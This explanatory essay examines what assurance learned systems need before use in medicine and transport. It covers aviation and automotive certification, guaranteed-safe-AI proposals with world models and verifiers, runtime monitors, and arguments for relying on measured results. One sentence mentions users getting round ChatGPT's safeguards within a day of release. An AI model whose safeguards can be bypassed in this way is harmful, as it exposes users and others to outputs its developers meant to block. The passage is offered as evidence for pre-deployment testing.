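# Trust in AI for high-risk uses: what can be guaranteed before deployment in medicine and transport

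## Trust, reliability and why learned systems are hard to certify

A learned component is a part of a system that engineers fit to data instead of programming with explicit rules. Learned components now read medical scans and steer passenger cars without a human driver. A wrong output in either use can injure or kill someone, so hospitals, manufacturers and regulators have to decide what they need to know about a component before people rely on it.

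Industry has settled ways of deciding whether to trust ordinary software in aircraft and cars. The strictest is certification, in which an outside body states in writing that a product meets specified requirements. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), Tambon, Laberge and colleagues reviewed 217 papers, with an emphasis on transport, and concluded that no certification method yet existed for learned software. Aviation regulators have since been drafting rules for such software. The difficulty of certifying it starts with how engineers make it.

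### Training, testing and distribution shift

Most of the learned components discussed here are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Suppose a carmaker wants a network that detects pedestrians. Its engineers take 10,000 photographs while driving around one city over a summer, and people label each one "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The engineers set aside 2,000 photographs and train the network on the other 8,000, using a procedure that adjusts the weights little by little until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels.

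Then they run the network on the held-out test set, the 2,000 photographs not used in training. If it gets 1,960 right, its measured accuracy is 98%. They can reasonably expect about the same accuracy on further summer photographs from that city, although no theory fully explains why large networks do so well on pictures outside their training data.

In January people wear hoods and carry umbrellas, the sun sits low and snow covers the kerbs. The network now receives pictures that differ from those the engineers used to build and test it, which is called distribution shift. The 98% figure no longer applies, even though the software has not changed. The true figure may be 97% or 70%, and the engineers cannot tell which from the summer test set.

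### Trust and trustworthiness

Whether drivers trust the detector is a separate question from whether it deserves their trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) treat trust as an attitude of the user. A person trusts a system when she believes that it will keep a contract and accepts that she may be harmed if it does not. "Contract" here means any stated expectation, such as "reports every pedestrian within 50 metres in daylight". Trustworthiness is the system's capacity to keep the contract. People misuse a system when they trust it more than it deserves, and leave a good one unused when they trust it too little.

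Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a system warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To check this, they propose measuring how much users trust the system, secretly making it worse or better, and then measuring again. If users trusted the system because of its polished screen, their trust will not change. Jacovi and colleagues accept the odd consequence that trust in a perfectly good system can be unwarranted, because the user may be right only by luck.

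Warranted trust can come from two sources, and the paper illustrates both with a doctor. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies for her advice, because he can see how she reasons. This is called intrinsic trust, and it requires that the user understand the system's actual reasoning and that this reasoning match his existing idea of good reasoning. A layman cannot gain it for an expert task, however simple the model, because he does not know what to look for.

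A patient may instead trust a doctor because of the doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. This is extrinsic trust, which rests on a tested record. For a learned component, extrinsic trust means trusting the test. The user must assume that the test data are correctly labelled and resemble future cases, that distribution shift will stay negligible, and that the score measures the behavior promised in the contract. The carmaker's 98% does not guarantee that any of these assumptions hold. It also counts all mistakes equally, even though missing a child is a very different error from mistaking a lamp-post for a person.

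### Three promises for a medical system

Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, applies the distinction to hospitals. He argues that clinicians start to use a system because its outputs make sense to them, but that a hospital should decide whether to deploy it based on evidence of its performance. He groups that evidence under three promises, and much of it concerns calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual outcomes. For example, if a calibrated model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having depression, about 80 of them have it.

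| Promise | Evidence from the developer | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: stated probabilities match outcomes | Overall performance and calibration figures | Either departs materially from its level at deployment |
| Scope and equity: the developer states whom the system is for, and it performs consistently across groups | The same figures by age, sex, ethnicity or clinical subtype | A group's figures depart materially from that level |
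| Shift and uncertainty: the system signals doubt about unfamiliar cases and passes them to a person | Measures of uncertainty, and how often the system declines to answer | These measures depart materially from that level |

The hospital's governance staff and its clinical safety officer check the evidence every year, and again after a model update or a change in the patient population. If they find a breach, they can have the model recalibrated or retrained, exclude a group of patients from its scope, or suspend it.

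Kelly illustrates the scheme with a prototype he helped develop, which uses records of 1,068 patients to sort referrals to a Danish online mental health service. Its calibration error was 4.10%. As noise in the data increased, accuracy stayed roughly level while the negative log-likelihood, a measure of uncertainty, rose as it should. A clinic could not compute that measure for a new patient, because it requires the true answer, but it could compute predictive entropy, another measure on Kelly's list.

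The larger weakness, which Kelly concedes, is that nobody has agreed on an acceptable threshold for many of these figures. He therefore defines a breach as a departure from the system's own starting level. This definition can be used to detect when a system gets worse, but not to determine whether it was good enough at the start.

### Deciding on the evidence before building

For high-risk uses, making trust a design priority means that the developer, the buyer and the regulator agree before anyone builds the system on what it must do, what evidence would show that it does it, and who will check. Engineers then design the system so that it can produce that evidence.

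Aviation already works this way. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes how the authority, in consultation with the manufacturer, first decides which regulations and special conditions apply to a new aircraft. The manufacturer then proposes how its development process will satisfy them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advises manufacturers to get early agreement on that proposal. A maker of learned components who trains a model first and looks for evidence afterwards reverses this order, and may be unable to get the evidence the regulator wants from that model.

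### How regulators approve conventional software

Approval of an airliner begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, ask how each could fail, and grade each failure condition by its worst effect. Rushby notes that a function that does the wrong thing, or acts when it should not, is often more dangerous than one that stops working.

FAA guidance sets a tolerable rate for each grade of failure condition. A major one may occur at most on the order of once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one (serious or fatal injury to a few people) once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one (many deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft) once in a billion, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. These limits apply to each failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The guidance also rules out any single failure that would lead to catastrophe, whatever its probability.

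The figure of one in a billion looks arbitrary, but Rushby gives a derivation. Take 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

Suppose that each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, which makes 100. If none of the 100 is to occur in the whole life of the type, each must have a rate of about

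1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A second derivation starts from the accident record of an earlier generation of aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours. System failures caused roughly a tenth of those, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, and dividing that rate by the same 100 conditions again gives 10⁻⁹. Both derivations assume the figure of 100, and the first uses a fleet that is small by present standards. With 1,000 aircraft and every condition exactly at its limit, the same arithmetic would predict about ten catastrophes. The number is best read as an aid to engineering judgement, which is how regulators describe it. The FAA adds that a calculation alone will generally not convince it.

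Engineers then divide the permitted risk among the aircraft's systems and add backups where one part cannot meet its share. *AMJ 25.1309*, older guidance on the European version of the rule, warns that a single protective technique, such as redundancy, is seldom adequate on its own.

Software enters at the bottom of this process, where the method changes. Engineers cannot test a complex program in every state it might reach, so the FAA accepts what it calls development assurance, a disciplined process meant to keep errors out. Under the guidelines for airborne software, DO-178C, developers write high-level requirements, refine them into detailed ones, and turn those into code. They must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code back to a requirement, so that the program does everything it should and nothing else. They test every requirement and measure how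 much of the code the tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must cover every possible outcome of every decision in the program. If no test reaches a stretch of code, something is wrong with the requirements, the tests or the code.

The guidelines are stricter for software whose failure could do more harm. The previous version set 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 28 for software at the second-lowest of its five levels. Rushby notes that the hazard analysis specifies failure rates, while the software objectives are all about correctness, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should establish a rate of 10⁻⁹. Still, the method had a good record in practice, and in 2011 he wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. He partly credited a cautious industry that changes its designs slowly and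 investigates every accident. He doubted that one standard would suit medical devices as well, because they vary much more than airliners.

### The pedestrian detector under the same rules

Cars have a comparable standard, ISO 26262, with four levels of rigour instead of aviation's five. Suppose the carmaker takes its detector through the steps.

In a hazard analysis, "fails to report a person in the road" is a clear failure condition with an obvious severity, but its causes are harder to identify. Conventional analysis covers broken hardware and programming bugs, and a detector can miss a person with neither, for example because the image is overexposed. Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics*, call such cases "algorithm associated hazards". Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis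 of ISO 26262*, rightly argue that the existing analysis of a wrong output's effects still applies. To find the causes, though, engineers must now list situations in the world as well as parts of the machine, and there are more situations than parts. One checklist for computer vision that Boniol and colleagues cite contains over 900 hazards. A newer automotive standard, known as SOTIF, addresses hazards that arise without any fault, but Tambon and colleagues found in it no strict criteria for the weaknesses peculiar to learned components.

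It is also hard to set a tolerable error rate, because errors per photograph don't translate directly into failures per hour. A detector that is wrong on 2% of photographs would, at 20 pictures a second, give 1,440 wrong answers an hour if its errors were evenly spread. But errors come in clusters, and one missed frame often does no harm. Even a good estimate of the error rate provides only a statistical guarantee, and dangerous scenes are rare in the data used to make the estimate.

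Backups help less with learned systems than with hardware. Boniol and colleagues examined a vision system that guides an aircraft along a taxiway and must not give an undetected wrong position more than once in 10 million hours. In their hypothetical division of that risk, each of the system's two vision components is allowed one undetected error in 10,000 hours, provided that no common failure misleads both. But both components use the left-hand camera, so glare in its lens could mislead both at once.

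The carmaker can write "identify pedestrians" as a requirement but cannot specify it fully, because nobody has a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers can state partial rules, such as a maximum height of nine feet. For the rest, they have the 8,000 training photographs. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that these are not an adequate substitute for a specification, since the set is incomplete and nothing guarantees that it is representative of real streets.

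Engineers cannot trace a given requirement to the weights that meet it in a neural network. The program code of a pedestrian detector multiplies and adds, and it would be much the same if the network recognised birds. The network detects pedestrians because of its weights, which it learned from photographs. As Goodloe writes in the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, "the data is the algorithm". Salay and colleagues warn that retraining on slightly different photographs may also rearrange the network internally, in which case the carmaker cannot simply reuse its earlier safety assessment.

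Engineers also learn much less from testing. Without a full specification, they cannot test the system requirement by requirement, only on the held-out photographs. They can measure coverage by checking that the tests activate every unit in the network, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very informative. Some techniques still apply, such as testing at the boundaries of the permitted inputs or deliberately damaging the network to see what happens. Boniol and colleagues judged that vision systems could meet two of the five main points in the airborne software guidelines: stating requirements and finishing within a bounded time.

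All this applies most strongly to perception tasks, such as reading a scan or spotting a pedestrian, which engineers do not yet know how to specify. Goodloe argues that engineers can check a learned system against a specification when they already know how to write one, as they do for aircraft collision avoidance, and he would start with such cases.

### Four views on what to require

People who accept this diagnosis still disagree about what should take the place of the missing steps.

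- Some hold that nobody should deploy a learned component in a high-risk use without a guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof, that it will stay within stated limits.
- Others think that a sufficiently long and honest record of measured results is enough, whether or not anyone can explain them.
- A third camp wants people to understand how a system reaches its outputs before they rely on it.
- Safety engineers often prefer a safety case, a structured argument that draws on proofs, tests and explanations to show that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

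## The view that guarantees must come before deployment

Supporters of the guarantee-first view want developers to provide a proof of safety, or a calculated limit on the risk of serious harm, before a system is used on roads or in clinics. They accept that this rule would hold back some safe systems.

### The argument

The case rests on five premises:

1. Some harms are permanent.
2. Every copy of a learned component has the same flaws.
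3. Many of the people at risk never agreed to be.
4. Tests miss rare failures.
5. Once a product is in use, its maker and its customers have strong reasons to keep it running.

If the premises hold, the evidence that a high-risk AI system is safe has to come before release, and it has to be stronger than a clean test record. Manufacturers of ordinary products often release them, watch for trouble and fix what goes wrong. That would be too late here, because the first sign of trouble would be a death or an injury, many units could fail in the same way, and the maker might resist withdrawing them.

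The premises of this view fit a driverless car better than a diagnostic tool. A car can kill a pedestrian within a second of a mistake, before anyone can step in. A diagnostic tool usually does harm more slowly, and a radiologist who also reads the scan may catch a missed tumour the same afternoon. Permanent harm becomes a serious worry in diagnosis when the tool alone decides which patients go home.

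Shared flaws matter equally in medicine and transport. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, but ten thousand cars with the same weights will tend to misread the same unusual scene. A model used in two hundred hospitals will likewise tend to miss the same unusual tumour, and a missed diagnosis may go unnoticed for months. A manufacturer can fix all ten thousand cars overnight, which is an advantage over human drivers, but only after somebody has noticed the flaw.

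Consent is mainly a problem for self-driving cars, because they put cyclists and others at risk who, unlike the passengers, did not choose the ride. A hospital can ask patients before using an AI diagnostic tool on them, although few could judge the risk. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that the public should ideally decide the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation.

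People who hold this view put most weight on rare failures. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users still found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. If a driverless car travels a million miles without a test driver intervening, that suggests a failure rate below about one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. The figure may no longer apply if other motorists get used to driverless cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Medical scans vary less than streets do, but a rare disease may still be missing from the test set.

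Commercial pressure affects both the adoption and the testing of AI in medicine and transport. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes how competition drives people to delegate to technology they do not understand. For example, a firm adopts a trading program whose profits nobody can explain, and firms that refuse to do the same lose out. A hospital that has cut its radiology posts because of a diagnostic tool cannot easily switch the tool off. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that developers must pay for thorough tests again with each new system, which tempts them to test less thoroughly. They expect proof methods to become cheaper with reuse.

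They use bridge-building as a precedent. According to the figures they cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Better steel and regular inspection presumably helped too, so the comparison is better evidence for having a theory than for relying on theory alone.

### How guaranteed safe AI would work

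Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose to build the guarantee from three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

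Suppose that a car drives at night on a wet road, and its makers want to guarantee that it never hits a person standing in its lane. That requirement is the specification. The world model, with figures invented for this example, has three lines:

- The car starts to brake within 0.5 seconds of detecting someone.
- The brakes slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second.
- The sensors report anyone in the lane within 30 metres.

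The verifier works out the stopping distance at speed *v*, which is 0.5*v* for the reaction time plus *v*² ÷ (2 × 5) for the braking. At 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h, this comes to

7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres.

The verifier can therefore approve any plan that keeps the car below 15 metres per second, and must reject faster ones.

Nobody can predict when a real pedestrian will step off the kerb. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model instead include everything a person might do, up to some maximum running speed. The verifier must then check the plan against every possibility. This makes the car slower, because many plans that would nearly always be safe now fail the check.

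The network that proposes the driving plan can remain a black box because the verifier checks the plan, not how the network produced it. The guarantee-first view therefore differs from the view that people must understand a system before they rely on it.

Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example also includes a runtime monitor, which separately checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold while the car is moving. On the wet road, it might measure how much the wheels slip. If an assumption fails, the monitor hands control to a backup system that has fewer safety rules to follow. The backup is essential because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

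The paper grades each of the three parts on its own scale, by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Level 4 for one part is therefore not equivalent to level 4 for another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
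| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Tests with randomly varied scenes |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly | Formal logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failure |
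| 5 | None needed, as the specification covers every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Such sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
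| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. The wet-road example easily meets this, since anyone can check the arithmetic. Its specification is at level 3. They rate hand-written world models at 4 or 5, which seems generous here because the line about the sensors is an assumption about a learned detector that only test data can support.

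### Verified AI and the UK programme

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry set out a similar programme in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022). As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, engineers first replace the neural network with a simpler mathematical model that they can analyse, then split the proof for the whole system into smaller proofs about its parts. Some parts, such as a pedestrian detector, have no specification of their own, so software works backwards to infer what the rest of the system requires of them. In the wet-road example, the detector would have to report anyone in the lane within 30 metres. Engineers also use formal methods while they train the network, and connect their proofs to checks made during operation. The mathematician Gitta Kutyniok likewise argues that reliable AI needs mathematical foundations, though some of her results concern what computers cannot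 compute.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the original goal was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

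The programme has since narrowed. In late 2025 it stopped a planned phase of machine-learning research just before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that it would probably have chosen no team, because it now expected many of the capabilities it wanted to be developed without its help. It moved £18 million from that phase into software tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

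ARIA then dropped its planned second call for projects on systems that combine software with physical machinery, and turned to cybersecurity. By December 2026, it was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann had become director and Dalrymple technical adviser. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because verified software components have already withstood sustained attack on a crewed helicopter.

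ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the method, and the plan still lists transport and medical devices as later targets. But the programme ends in late 2027. The physical projects already under way will finish as scheduled, and the one example featured from them concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. The programme has not yet demonstrated the guarantee-first view on a driverless car or a diagnostic tool.

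### The specification objection

A verifier needs a precise statement to check, but the carmaker could not write a complete one for "pedestrian". Tumours are no easier to specify, since two experts may label the same scan differently. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) classes such disagreement as a source of error that training cannot remove.

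In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not merely practical. Young reports ongoing work showing that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This result applies to the hardest cases, and engineers may be able to build systems that avoid them.

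The best reply, which Dalrymple and colleagues take from Seshia's group, is to write the specification for the whole car instead of the detector. The makers can then require the car to avoid any solid object above a certain size, without defining "pedestrian". Distances and speeds are easy to state formally, and a collision counts as a failure however the detector classified the object.

This works for much of driving, but some of the difficulty returns in the world model. The wet-road proof assumed that the sensors report everyone within 30 metres. If they miss one person in 10,000, the makers can no longer promise that the car will never hit anyone, and they can learn the miss rate only from photographs that people have labelled. Bensalem and colleagues found the same gap in a published specification for an unmanned aircraft. The specification refers to the horizontal distance to an intruding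 aircraft but does not allow for errors in the perception system's estimate of that distance.

A guarantee for a diagnostic tool has to cover whether its labels are correct, because applying the right label is the tool's whole job. Dalrymple and colleagues include a diagnostic agent among their examples. Its world model covers the human body and environmental factors, and its specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. This specification describes what a doctor would want, but not how anyone could check it formally. A hospital could specify something narrower, such as that the tool must refer every blurred scan to a radiologist. Proving that the tool does this would be useful, but it would not show that the tool reads clear scans correctly.

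Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest letting a neural network supply the meaning of a difficult word, such as "tumour", inside a formal specification (level 4 in the table). The proof would then be only as reliable as the network's interpretation of that word. Errors in the specification can also be hard to notice. Levine gives the example of a tool that correctly produces a formal proof, but of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended.

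### The world-model objection

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises a different objection, that formal proofs are about symbols rather than physical things such as a car on a road. His main example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs. Their proofs did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it. He argues that driverless cars are in the same position, because engineers verify properties of the onboard models but no car comes with a formal guarantee that it will not crash.

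This could happen with the wet-road proof. Suppose the road has frozen, and the brakes slow the car by only 2.5 metres per second every second. The proof's arithmetic is still correct, but the car now needs 52.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, and it hits a person 30 metres away at about 38 km/h.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and they offer a simple formula. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan with a proof will keep to its specification for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose that a car updates its plan 20 times a second, and that ε is one in a million. An hour contains 72,000 steps, and

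(1 − 0.000001)^72,000 ≈ 0.93.

So even with a flawless proof, the makers could promise only a 93% chance of an hour without a violation. To reduce the remaining 7% to aviation's figure of one in a billion per hour, ε would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The formula can overstate the risk, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to a violation. Even so, the guarantee depends far more on the quality of the model than on the rigour of the proof.

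Their other reply is that every method of ensuring safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right. A carmaker that relies on road tests also assumes that the roads will not freeze in a way its tests missed. Once the makers have written down an assumption, such as "the brakes achieve at least 5", a monitor can check it while the car is moving. But they can then promise safety only under the listed conditions, and the public may hear the promise without the conditions.

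Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson in the discussion below the essay. He argued that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable, and that each branch of engineering already has formal models grounded in experiment. Another commenter objected that these models are approximations for particular uses, and that engineers add large safety margins to cover what the models leave out. The two positions overlap, since Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to err on the side of caution. Such margins are practical for brakes but much less practical for the behaviour of a crowd.

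At present, the objection is close to decisive for the human body. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 modelled one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a person has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biological knowledge that some of these proposals require is something like a thousand years of progress away. Defenders answer that the proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain listed pathogens. That is a fair answer for synthesisers, but the question cannot be narrowed in the same way for a diagnostic tool, because its patients could have any condition.

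### Whether "provable" methods provide a guarantee

Bensalem and colleagues want rigorous guarantees, which gives their criticism of existing methods more weight. They conclude that none of these methods provides a provable guarantee for a real learned system. Methods that give exact answers can handle only small networks. Methods that compute only a bound can handle up to about 10,000 hidden units, but modern networks have millions or billions. Testing can handle large networks, but high coverage of a network's units is not very informative, as Goodloe also warned. Engineers can hope that a short, well-specified program contains no errors, but they can't hope the same of neural networks, because failures in them are too easy to find.

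They propose to aim for a statistical guarantee, in two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the system as a whole, to find out which failures of the learned component would be dangerous. They then examine the component itself, and work out how its error rate carries through to the system. The result has the form

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

For example, if ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, the makers could be more than 99% confident that the component's error rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

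They think no network would meet a demanding limit by itself, so they pair the network with a runtime monitor. The monitor's designers record the network's internal activity on many known cases and group similar cases into "boxes". The monitor accepts the network's answer if a new case falls into a box of cases the network got right, and rejects it if the box holds cases the network got wrong. The number of known cases in a box determines how confident the designers can be about new cases that land there. They also estimate how often new cases will fall into any box at all.

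The scheme was incomplete in 2023 because Bensalem and colleagues left the formula for combining the two calculations to future work. Distribution shift, such as a change of scanner, could also invalidate the scheme. A monitor that rejects every input never lets a mistake through but is useless, so a hospital would need to know how many scans the tool sends back to its radiologists as well as how many it gets wrong.

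### What would count as enough

Hardly anyone who holds this view insists on a proof that failure is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a sound upper limit on the probability of harm if it came from an explicit world model and specification, and they see a place for cheaper tests alongside such methods. Omohundro focuses on infrastructure and wants proofs that a stated class of attackers cannot break stated rules, such as a rule that hardware must not leak its cryptographic keys. Bensalem and colleagues think it is infeasible to guarantee no failures in an open environment, and would settle for a statistical limit based on data from actual use.

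Max Tegmark, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, discusses general-purpose AI rather than cars or scans. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he says such systems should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least", and compares them to drugs. The comparison weakens the demand for proof, because regulators learn how safe a drug is mainly from clinical trials. A carmaker with a statistical safety bound based on millions of recorded miles might satisfy Bensalem and colleagues, and perhaps Tegmark. Dalrymple and colleagues would not be satisfied, because they would ask what model of the road justifies applying that bound to future miles.

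Proponents of this view also have not settled how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple, Bensalem and their colleagues give no figure for a car or a diagnostic tool. Ammann considers it an open research problem how the people affected should choose one.

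## The view that measured results are enough

People rely every day on things that nobody can prove safe. Patients take drugs whose action no one fully understands, and passengers get into taxis without a theory of how the driver's brain works. Supporters of the measured-results view think regulators should judge learned components the same way. On this view, people may rely on a system that does better than the available alternatives in fair tests of its intended task, even if nobody can prove that it will keep working or explain how it works. Supporters can answer Dalrymple and colleagues' request for a model of the road by pointing out that nobody has one for human drivers either.

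### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made the case for relying on measured results in medicine, in response to people who want a diagnostic system to justify its advice as a good specialist would. He accepts that demand in a field like structural engineering, where engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to calculate what a design will bear and explain why they chose it. He argues that medicine lacks this kind of understanding.

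Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century on evidence that patients got better, without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century on the same kind of evidence, and the reason it works is still uncertain.

Doctors have made serious mistakes by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers expected large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial of the supplements early because the people taking them had more lung cancer and more deaths than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers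 usually have a theory of why they should work.

London adds that doctors' own reasoning is often opaque. A doctor who decides whether a trial result applies to an older patient with three other illnesses draws on experience that she can't fully put into words. An equally qualified colleague may decide differently. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London also writes that professionals routinely overestimate their skill at such predictions and undervalue statistical methods. Software has an advantage here because a hospital can run 10,000 old scans through it and count the mistakes.

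If the most accurate systems are also the hardest to explain, then insisting on an explanation leads to avoidable deaths. Suppose an opaque tool finds 94 of every 100 tumours and a model simple enough for people to follow finds 90. In a country with 10,000 such tumours a year, choosing the simpler model means missing 400 more. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that some benefit to patients makes up for the loss. Researchers disagree about how often such a gap in accuracy exists, and this part of the argument applies only where it does.

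London applies the same reasoning to a well-known case that critics use against opaque systems. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as *less* likely to die than others, because hospitals were sending asthmatics straight to intensive care and the extra care was saving them. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who tends to die under normal hospital care, and would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who could safely do without that care. He would approve a system only for the exact decision on which it has been tested. But somebody still has to notice that the two uses differ, and that is easier with a model people can read.

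London asks for much more evidence than a good test score like the carmaker's 98%. He wants regulators to name the tasks a system may perform, as they name the conditions a drug may treat. Developers should test it on data from several different settings and look for where its accuracy breaks down. Before hospitals adopt it, a trial should compare it with normal care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Audits should continue afterwards.

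### When a reliable process justifies belief

London's argument is about medical practice. In *Grounds for trust* (2018), the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek give a more general account of when someone may believe the output of a process that nobody can check. They write about computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for a person to inspect. They call a process opaque to someone who can't access and check every step that justifies its result. If believing a result required such checking, nobody could justifiably believe a large simulation.

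Their alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. A good cup today gives you reason to expect another tomorrow if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made it by luck. You don't need to know how the machine works. In the same way, a researcher is justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation is reliable.

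Oddly, in Goldman's version the coffee drinker can be justified without having any reason to think that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek drop this feature for computers and require a researcher who relies on a method to be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. Those reasons depend on further methods, which need reasons too, and they leave open where the chain ends.

They describe four kinds of evidence:

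- Verification and validation, which they define more narrowly than safety engineers do. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis, in which researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, but one gave a total of people affected that was 5 to 10% larger.
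- The history of which techniques have worked and which have failed.
- Expert knowledge, both of the subject and of the software.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic, and consider verification and validation stronger. They have no way to measure how much each kind of evidence should count, and the ranking can change. In climate science, where validation data are scarce, expert judgement matters more.

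*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the account to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three groups. The first is technical performance, such as error rates and tests on unfamiliar data. The second is whether the system makes proper use of scientific concepts and expert knowledge. The third is whether it survives debate and attempts at replication in the wider community.

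Durán shows why measured results are not enough with a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016. They trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that the network's output does not justify believing that a man is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on law and social circumstances, and no accepted science connects it with the shape of a mouth. Similarly, a hospital should ask whether "cancer" in the test data for a detector with an excellent score means a biopsy result or one radiologist's opinion.

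A system may also be reliable in only one place. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as a success in the United States, although he notes reports that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Watson was not necessarily wrong when it disagreed with them, but the disagreement means that a hospital in Seoul could not rely on the American record alone.

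Bad results also matter, because people lose their justification for believing a system that keeps failing. Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of software errors that its makers had not tested for thoroughly. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to catch a software failure. Durán treats each of these facts as a sign of unreliability.

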